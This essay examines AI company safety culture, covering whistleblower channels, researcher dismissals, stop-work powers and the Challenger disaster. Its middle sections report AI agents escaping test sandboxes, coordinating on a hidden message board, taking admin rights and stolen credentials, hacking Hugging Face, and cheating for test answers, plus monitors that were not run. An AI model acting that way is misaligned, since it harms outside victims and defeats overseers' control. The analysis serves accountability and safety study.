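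Anonymity protects people less in a small team, where a report may describe something only two people could have seen. It also makes it hard to ask the reporter questions. NASA's aviation reporting scheme avoids the second problem by removing names only after a report has arrived, and an AI company could copy it by paying an outside body to receive reports.

Staff also need to know what the company has decided. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for testing and safeguarding dangerous models, lets any employee report a suspected violation. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the internal advice on it, within limits for highly sensitive information. The right to ask may be more valuable than the right to report, because people can't object to a decision they don't know about.

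### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Former employees can be a company's best-informed critics, so the agreements they sign when they leave are part of its reporting system. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree not to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned.

The next month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

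Platformer found the accusations thin. In the accompanying press coverage, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer also noted that the agreements might explain why the signatories said so little. An outsider could not tell whether they had little to report or were not free to say more, which is a good argument against such agreements.

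Confidentiality and non-disparagement need separate treatment. A company has good reasons to keep its model weights and security weaknesses secret, and safety sometimes depends on that secrecy. A promise never to criticise the company protects its reputation, and covers even opinions that reveal no secrets. OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous language, and it created a hotline for anonymous concerns.

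### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. Around the end of September it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who were all on its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

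OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared such information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

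OpenAI said in a public statement that the firings of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An internal memo quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had violated policy more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

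The researchers dispute this. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, each give an explanation:

- Korbak dealt with METR while OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation, and tried to follow them as they stood. He says the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.
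- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he checked with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

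Outsiders can't decide between these accounts, since OpenAI has published no details and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. They can still ask whether the process met the standards of a just culture.

Such a process begins by establishing what the rule was. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the letter describes policies that were changing from week to week. The company could show each researcher the rule in question and the date it took effect. The next step is to apply British Airways' test of whether a reasonably prudent colleague with the same training would have done the same. If Balesni's managers approved what he shared, they bear part of the responsibility, but the case looks very different if he concealed it from them.

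How people respond to a mistake also matters. By Wang's account, she responded as a reporting culture needs people to, and punishing that would teach others to keep quiet. But if OpenAI is right about repeated violations, Reason's warning against sparing habitual rule-breakers also applies.

Finally, someone with no stake in the outcome should hear both sides and give written reasons. Korbak says he received nothing in writing. The three also say that an allegation about a board-level memo was never put to them.

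The dismissals could deter others even if they were justified, because the remaining staff act on what they believe happened. Wang described the message to them as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". No survey has measured how many colleagues took it that way. An anonymous survey, one of the Code's own indicators, would be an inexpensive way to find out.

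The Code's indicator on retaliation might not have helped these researchers, because it is most naturally read as protecting people who take information to the authorities, and METR is a private non-profit. Staff who work with outside evaluators therefore need written rules on what they may share, with whom, and who must approve it first. Korbak and colleagues asked for such rules, and the OpenAI memo expresses strong agreement with their recommendations.

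They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR. That has not happened. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, and includes a protocol on discussions with employees. The access looks narrower than the "employee level" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees, but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

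### Giving people the power to stop work

The power to stop work should be easiest to use when there is the least time to act. The engineer on shift should be able to pause a training run without asking anyone, but restarting it should require more people and more thought. A pause usually wastes only some hours of chip time, because developers save copies of a model as it trains and can resume from the last one.

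Some safeguards can stop work without a human decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. According to a Japanese news report on them, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models in environments without internet access and halts the work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Research systems can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

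Even when a shutdown is technically fast, someone has to order it. If the shutdown takes about 36 seconds but the engineer on shift needs six hours to reach a person with permission, the human delay is about 600 times as long as the technical one. Companies can find such delays by rehearsing. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous red-teaming, which won't necessarily reveal that the only person who can approve a shutdown is unreachable.

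Internal deployment is harder to stop than training because much of the company may already depend on the model for its work. Keeping an older model ready as a replacement makes the decision to stop much easier.

### Advice or a veto

Decisions about release usually involve senior people and more time, and companies differ over how much power to give their safety experts. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the test results and safeguards but only makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group, which cannot "filibuster" a decision.

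There is a reasonable case for letting one person decide on a release after hearing from advisers who can't block it. One identifiable person then answers for the decision, and a divided committee can't block a release by failing to meet. The advisers may also speak more freely, since executives have less reason to fill the group with allies.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the advisers depend on OpenAI's leadership, which appoints them to one-year terms and picks their chair. The chair settles the group's position when necessary, but a chair who keeps recommending delay needs to be reappointed by the leaders whose plans are being delayed. Giving the group a veto would change little, because its members would have the same reason not to use it. Secure terms and appointment by the board would probably help more.

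The board's power to reverse a decision also has limits. Withdrawing a model from customers doesn't undo an attack or retrieve a stolen copy, so a power to delay release is more useful in such cases. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) stated that the board committee had authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The framework it published two months later mentions the committee's reviews and the board's power to reverse decisions, but its description of the committee's role doesn't explicitly include a power to delay. The two documents may describe the same arrangement, but staff should not have to work that out just before a launch.

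The advisory design was still in force in mid-2026. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it announced its governance framework in May. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. By then the company was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

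Under the 2025 text, if a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A rule like this has an advantage over advice or a veto because leaders commit to it before they know which product it will delay. However, people still have to agree that the model has reached the threshold.

Other companies have divided the power differently. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to proceed, and they had to inform the board and an outside trust before doing so. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had internal councils approve the response when a model reached a warning level, but did not specify which council. Both companies have since revised these documents.

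A company that finds a veto too strong and advice too weak could let its risk officer's objection pause work for five working days. The chief executive could overrule the objection sooner only in writing, with a copy to the board committee. An officer could use this power several times a year without risking their career, which is unlikely to be true of a veto.

### One concern, from report to decision

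Suppose a company has made all these arrangements and is five weeks from a launch. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, an engineer notices that a model in training has tried eleven times to contact a server outside its sealed environment. From the log, every attempt appears to have failed.

| Deadline | What should happen | How the concern can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2.15 a.m. | The engineer pauses the run and calls the safety lead on duty | The engineer decides that failed attempts don't count |
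| Monday, 9 a.m. | A written report goes to the engineer's manager and the risk officer at the same time | The manager alone receives it and passes it on as a network fault |
| Monday, 5 p.m. | The risk officer names an investigator and tells the engineer who it is | The report sits in a shared inbox |
| Wednesday | The investigator, with full logs and enough computing power, reports what happened | The logs have been overwritten, or the research team won't release them |
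| Thursday | The head of research proposes a fix, the risk officer gives a written opinion and the chief executive decides whether to restart | The meeting ends without a decision and someone restarts the run |
| Friday | The engineer receives the decision with reasons, and can appeal to the board committee | Nobody replies, so the engineer doesn't bother next time |

If nine in ten concerns get through each of these six steps, and the steps fail independently, only about 53 per cent get through all six. A second, fully separate route with the same record would raise the share that gets through at least one route to 78 per cent. The gain shrinks if both routes pass through the same manager. These figures are illustrative, but a company can lose many warnings this way without anybody trying to suppress one.

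Suppose that on Tuesday the investigator finds a twelfth attempt, which succeeded. The model had found a password and entered another company's server. The apparent near miss may now be a serious incident, and the Code sets some of the deadlines. Signatories send the authorities an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that their model was involved. The deadline is two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone has died, and 15 days if there has been serious harm to health, property or the environment. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

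The five days start when the company becomes aware, and executives could argue about when that was. They could count from Tuesday, when the investigator found the break-in, and report by Sunday. If the first report had sat unread in an inbox for a week, they might try to count from the day someone opened it, gaining time from the company's own delay. It is safer to count from 2 a.m. on Monday, when the engineer read the log, and report by Saturday.

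## How safety culture breaks down and how the breakdown shows

Safety cultures mostly decay through small decisions that somebody can defend. For example, a company that counts a reporting deadline from the most convenient day may never hear a complaint. The table lists four common failures, the sign of each, and a harmless explanation to rule out before drawing conclusions.

| Failure | Visible sign | Harmless explanation |
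|---|---|---|
| Schedule pressure | Testing periods shrink while launch dates stay put | Automated tests now do the same work faster |
| Normalisation of deviance | Managers grant the same exception repeatedly, or move a limit after a result breaks it | New evidence showed that the old limit was too strict |
| Bad news does not travel upwards | Executives learn of a problem from outsiders, or learn that another team knew weeks ago | The problem was new and nobody inside knew |
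| People who object leave | Safety staff resign in clusters and nobody of similar views replaces them | Rivals pay more, and AI staff change jobs often |

Apparent signs of a weakening safety culture sometimes have harmless explanations. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test its models for safety, in some cases from months to days. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* attributes the cut to a desire to stay ahead of rival labs. OpenAI responded that automation had made its testing more efficient. Checking whether the shorter tests still find what the longer ones found would settle the question. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

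The failures also make one another more likely. A fixed deadline makes an exception tempting, and an exception that does no harm becomes a precedent. Staff then stop reporting problems their managers have already accepted, and those most bothered by this look for other jobs.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent most of a decade on the case and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She concluded that managers and engineers had largely followed NASA's rules and had reasoned their way to the disaster over several years. She had expected to find that managers had broken rules to keep to a schedule.

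The first damage appeared on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, when gas eroded one of the rings. The design allowed for no erosion, so engineers investigated. Tests suggested that a ring with much deeper damage would still seal, and a second ring sat behind the first, so they judged the risk acceptable and the shuttle kept flying. When erosion came back on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and every safe landing seemed to confirm their analysis. In 1985 gas burned through a primary ring and damaged the one behind it. NASA placed a formal restriction on further launches, but a manager waived it for each flight that followed.

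Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved knew about the anomaly, studied it and recorded their reasons for accepting it, so she meant something narrower than carelessness.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying below 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The seals on that flight had been badly damaged, and the next morning was forecast to be much colder. NASA's managers challenged the evidence. The engineers had made their charts in a few hours, and the charts were poor. They showed damage on a warm flight and the cold one, but left out the flights without damage. When those flights are included, the link between cold and damage is clear, since all four of the coldest launches had damaged seals, compared with three of the roughly 20 warmer ones.

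Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice, and the senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure mattered mostly because it changed what counted as a good argument. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but on the night before the Challenger launch they had to prove that it was unsafe. She used "structural secrecy" to describe how large organisations split up information and shorten it as it passes upward, which can leave senior people uninformed without anybody lying to them.

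Others were harder on the managers. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had warned in writing six months earlier that the seals could cost lives, thought they had behaved unethically. If the managers knowingly gambled, NASA needed better managers, but if Vaughan was right, better managers would probably have launched too. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, with different people in charge, favours Vaughan's explanation. Another seven astronauts died after a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

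An inspector could have found the trouble before Challenger flew, because the waivers were on paper. An AI company can keep a similar record of every exception to its frontier safety framework, and someone outside the project should read it from time to time to look for repeated exceptions.

### What happened between OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Agents are models that use software tools to work through tasks by themselves. OpenAI ran the test in sealed environments that should have kept most of the agents off the internet and apart from each other. An unreleased research model did most of the damage.

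Press reports disagreed about the dates, so nearly all the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. The date of the 27 June alert comes from OpenAI's longer technical report, also published on 26 August, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
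|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for others in a shared internal service | |
| 26 May | One reached the internet against the rules | In late May a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator rights over the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and the run continued |
| 4–8 July | Their activity crashed the service | Staff opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
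| 8 July | They got back onto the internet and rebuilt their message board | |
| 11–12 July | They broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | |
| 13–19 July | They turned back to OpenAI's own networks | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | They gained full control of a research cluster | A security alert led staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI made the connection, told Hugging Face and went public |

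How long the agent's activity went unnoticed depends on where the count starts. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of a week, which is close to the eight days between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert of 19 July. But the first forbidden internet access came 54 days before that alert, and for most of that time somebody at OpenAI had already seen part of the problem.

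The agents took some private data from Hugging Face and credentials for its databases, cloud services and internal messaging. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. An anonymous explainer, *The Hugging Face Incident*, counts about 1,200 agents with some involvement, roughly 700 of which took part in the attack. Some agents declined to join in, but METR looked for any that had tried to warn a human and found none. A company therefore can't rely on its models to use the speak-up channel.

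The agents were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the message board were from that group. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They carried on because they had read that the grader also checked how they found the answer. OpenAI's own version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

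### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least three good chances to stop this before anyone outside was hurt. The first was in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled the July security incident never learned what the team saw then. This seems to have been what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which one group holds a fact that another group needs, rather than deliberate suppression.

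The alert on 27 June gave OpenAI a second chance to intervene. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI let the run continue and took the shared service offline only after it failed on 4 July.

The third chance is the most instructive because people were already working on the problem by then. The security team blocked a route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. Testing resumed within about three days of the incident being opened. The team had repaired the software competently, but nobody yet understood what the models had been doing with it, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out.

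The evidence only partly supports calling all this normalisation of deviance. The engineers Vaughan studied examined the damage and wrote down why they accepted it. No public document describes anybody at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour in May or June and deciding that it was tolerable. People may have done so, since models that cheat on tests are a familiar nuisance and OpenAI had invested heavily in catching them. They may equally have been too busy to look. The remedy would be a rule about repeated exceptions in the first case and more staff or fewer alerts in the second.

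Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Large companies receive many security alerts, and OpenAI has not said how many others arrived that week or how many were false. But it concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

OpenAI's failure to run its reasoning monitors on these tests is harder to excuse. The monitors checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and OpenAI ran them on many training runs and on most internal coding work. It had a reason to remove some safeguards from the tests, because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks, but monitoring the model wouldn't have changed its score. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That figure is somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned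 from this incident.

Schedule pressure is the least certain factor. OpenAI's account doesn't list it as a cause, and the restart within three days suggests haste but doesn't prove it.

### How the incident came out

Hugging Face was the first to tell the public, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days later. It took only two days from its own alert to find the agents, connect them to the attack and disclose it, so the delay was in noticing the attack. OpenAI says its alert began the investigation, but a company should not need a victim's press statement to help it discover that its models have attacked somebody.

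The details came more slowly. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full 37-page technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to an article on the two reports (Fortune, 2026).

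That week includes the attack but almost none of what an investigator of safety culture would want to examine. The May sighting, the June alert and the 5 July repair came before it, and the alert that finally worked came after. The outsiders could therefore study the agents in depth, but most of the public information about the staff comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

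Headlines that called the agents "rogue" raised a similar problem. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed with the label: "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) go further in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that such words could give the company a defence by drawing the official investigations now under way towards the model's behaviour and away from management's decisions.

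They are partly right. OpenAI's public account covers the agents' conduct at length and the company's own handling of the warnings in a few paragraphs. But the conduct does need explaining. OpenAI found that forbidden communication between agents had increased during a training run, and a manager deciding whether to continue the run would want to know that. The first Soviet account of Chernobyl neglected the reactor, and an account of this incident could make the opposite mistake by describing the agents in detail and hardly mentioning the people who ran them.

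Besides repairing software, OpenAI locked away the research model, paused some training and extended its monitoring. It also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that the Thiokol engineers could not meet, because uncertainty now leads to a pause.

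### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

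OpenAI's agents had to get around controls, whereas Anthropic's models met no barrier where everybody assumed there was one. The mistake was what Reason calls a latent condition, and somebody could have found it beforehand by trying to reach an ordinary website from inside the test. The actions of Anthropic's models were also more excusable, because their instructions were false.

Anthropic did not accept the excuse and judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which do not include a separate one that UK government testers reported. Anthropic could have judged the models less strictly, and it deserves credit for not doing so. But its verdict concerns the models, and leaves open why nobody had checked the connection and how many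 of the four incidents happened after somebody could have noticed the first.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the more safety-minded company. Both companies had such incidents within months of each other, which suggests that one firm's bad habits can't be the whole explanation. Both were testing strong hacking ability in environments that staff trusted too much. A sceptic could say the two companies share a culture as well as a technology, because they recruit from the same small group of people.

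### Three resignations

Jan Leike led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions. He resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said his team had struggled to get computing power. Later that month he joined Anthropic.

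Fortune (2024) reported in August that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most tasks) had dropped from about 30 to 16. Kokotajlo, who had left before helping to organise the Right to Warn letter, described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. He suspected that many of the others who had left shared his belief that OpenAI was not ready for what it was building, but he could not speak for all of them.

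Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt"; sceptics often suspect that such warnings help make the companies' products look powerful. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's post. Because they still had jobs to lose, their agreement carries more weight.

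David Robinson's resignation the following month bears most directly on safety culture. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He had also helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. On 3 October The Atlantic published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and was failing to take the care he thought necessary.

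新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article that paraphrases the essay at length, describes an episode missing from OpenAI's August account. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response to the Hugging Face incident, but they failed again. A monitor raised an alarm, but nothing shut the model down, and a person ended the training run two and a half hours later. That is five times the 30 minutes OpenAI now allows for its most severe alerts. If the episode came before the 30-minute rule, it may help explain why OpenAI wanted one. If it came after, and the alert was that severe, staff did not follow the rule.

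### The dispute over trial and error

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system, watches for problems and improves the safeguards before releasing a stronger one. Robinson's central objection is that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems do. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports this objection, quoting TechCrunch.

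The arithmetic supports his claim, though "guarantees" is a strong word. If each launch has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in 12 launches is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. Learning from mistakes lowers the chance of failure, but the expected damage can still rise even when a company learns fast. If each new generation of models halves the chance of failure but triples the damage a failure would do, the expected damage rises by half each time (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on whether the damage from a failure grows faster than the chance of one falls.

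Robinson wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, where planning is slow and layers of redundancy keep one wrong button from causing a disaster. According to 新智元, he had never, to his knowledge, met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience in preventing plane crashes or reactor meltdowns. He also wants a new science that can establish whether models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones. He expects the push for large changes to come from outside because OpenAI is too busy moving fast to consider them.

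An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and partly disputes OpenAI's older, fuller case for iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected powerful AI to arrive in a single jump, so it held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. This view has a lot of merit, because millions of users find faults that no test team would think of, and a fault in a weak system does little harm. Mowshowitz objects to treating the GPT-2 decision as merely silly. He argues that people will draw the wrong lesson from it unless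 they understand exactly why it was a mistake.

Learning by trial and error requires failures that are small enough to survive and that somebody notices. In July 2026 the harm was limited, but nobody noticed the failure for weeks. The model was never deployed. It was an internal research model running without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI had developed good safeguards through experience with released products, but had not applied them to its most dangerous work. It later found that its ordinary product set-up could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold.

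Robinson's comparison also has weaknesses. Aviation and nuclear power became safe partly by trial and error, through decades of investigating crashes and near misses. Their engineers also know far more about how a turbine or a valve fails than anyone knows about how a model does. Even redundant parts can fail together, as Challenger's O-rings did. By calling for a new science, Robinson more or less admits that the old methods won't be enough.

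OpenAI and Robinson disagree less than the headlines suggested. OpenAI says it holds models back when necessary, which already departs from pure trial and error, and Robinson doesn't object to learning from experience. They differ over who carries the burden of proof before the next step. OpenAI's approach seems reasonable for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, but Robinson has the better argument when a model can break into other companies' computers, because the first failure may be irreversible.

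### What resignations and anonymous accounts can show

People who leave an AI company are not a random sample of its staff. Contented employees mostly stay, and so do some unhappy ones who have mortgages or unvested shares. Leavers also have interests of their own. After Robinson's essay appeared, some readers demanded that anyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). That information would be useful, but a leaver's finances can also count in their favour. Kokotajlo, for example, was prepared to give up shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth rather than sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

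The kind of claim matters more than the motive behind it. Someone with the logs can check the claim that two and a half hours passed between the alarm and the shutdown. Leike's complaint about computing power can also be checked, since OpenAI has records of who used its chips. "The culture is broken" is a judgement, and it deserves weight in proportion to what the person could see. Robinson oversaw a dozen safety reports, so he saw a great deal of how launches were run, though perhaps less of how researchers behaved between them. A warning about human extinction is a forecast, and even if correct, it may contain little information about whether anybody at the company reads its alerts.

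Anonymous accounts need more care, because readers can't judge what the source could have known. The anonymous employees quoted in five different articles may also be the same two people. Such accounts are most useful for working out which documents to ask for.

Korbak and colleagues, whom OpenAI dismissed days before Robinson's essay appeared, wrote in a letter that until then staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, which they called part of what made the company special. Robinson described a company that takes too little care. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can let staff object freely and still launch products without enough care. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition on slowing AI development. That is better evidence of widespread concern than any single resignation, because the signatories gave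 their views while staying in their jobs.

Resignations also change who remains at the company. Suppose a safety team has 30 people, 12 of whom would object to a risky launch. If 14 people leave, including 10 of those 12, the share who would object falls from 40 per cent to 12.5 per cent. In the next anonymous survey, the team will probably report being happier than before.

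## How a company decides whether to pay for a safety feature

When the people most likely to object have left a company, those who remain still have to decide how much to spend on safety. A safety feature may need more computing power, for example when a second model checks every answer before the customer sees it. It may also delay a launch or make the model less useful, because a model that refuses to help bomb-makers will also refuse to help some chemistry students. And it takes up the time of engineers who could be building something customers would pay for.

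AI researchers use "safety tax" or "alignment tax" to mean what a developer gives up by building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. According to Wiktionary, the term "alignment tax" first appeared in a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In an explainer on the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara warn that the word "tax" can mislead, since it covers developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to release the unsafe version. At the other extreme, the safe version does nothing useful, and the company must choose between an unsafe model and no model. Dakara and markovial expect real cases to fall in between.

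LessWrong's *alignment tax* describes two ways Christiano saw to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can be willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it. Research has already reduced some of this tax. Anthropic built filters to stop people tricking its models into giving dangerous help. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filters added 23.7 per cent to the computing power used to run the model and made it refuse about one extra ordinary conversation in every 260. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a more efficient successor.

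Safety training can also reduce a model's general ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reasoning model lost more ability the safer it became. Various methods reduce this loss, but a small loss usually remains.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is easy to add and barely reduces the model's abilities. A company needs a good safety culture mainly to adopt techniques that are still hard to add or still make the model much less capable.

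### A decision rule

A simple rule can show what such a decision depends on. The company adopts the feature if:

believed fall in the chance of disaster × (own loss + w × loss to others) > cost

Here w is the weight the company gives to harm suffered by other people. At w = 0 it counts only its own losses, and at w = 1 it counts a dollar of someone else's loss the same as a dollar of its own.

As an illustration, suppose a feature costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The disaster would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $1 trillion. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*), so $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths.

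The feature is worth 0.1 per cent of $50 billion, or $50 million, to the company, which is well short of the cost. It is worth 0.1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, to everyone else. The company therefore adopts it only if it counts at least $150 million of that $1 billion, so w must exceed 0.15.

A company with w = 0 refuses to pay for the feature, even though it costs $200 million and has an expected benefit of $1.05 billion. Economists call this a market failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains more generally that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, so developers may have too little incentive to prevent them. A company also can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it does.

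Now suppose that staff soften bad news when they report to the executives, who then believe the feature cuts the risk by only 0.01 percentage points. They estimate an expected benefit of $5 million for the company and $100 million for everyone else. They refuse even at w = 1, because $105 million is less than $200 million. Executives who care about strangers as much as about their own company then make the same decision as executives who don't care about strangers at all.

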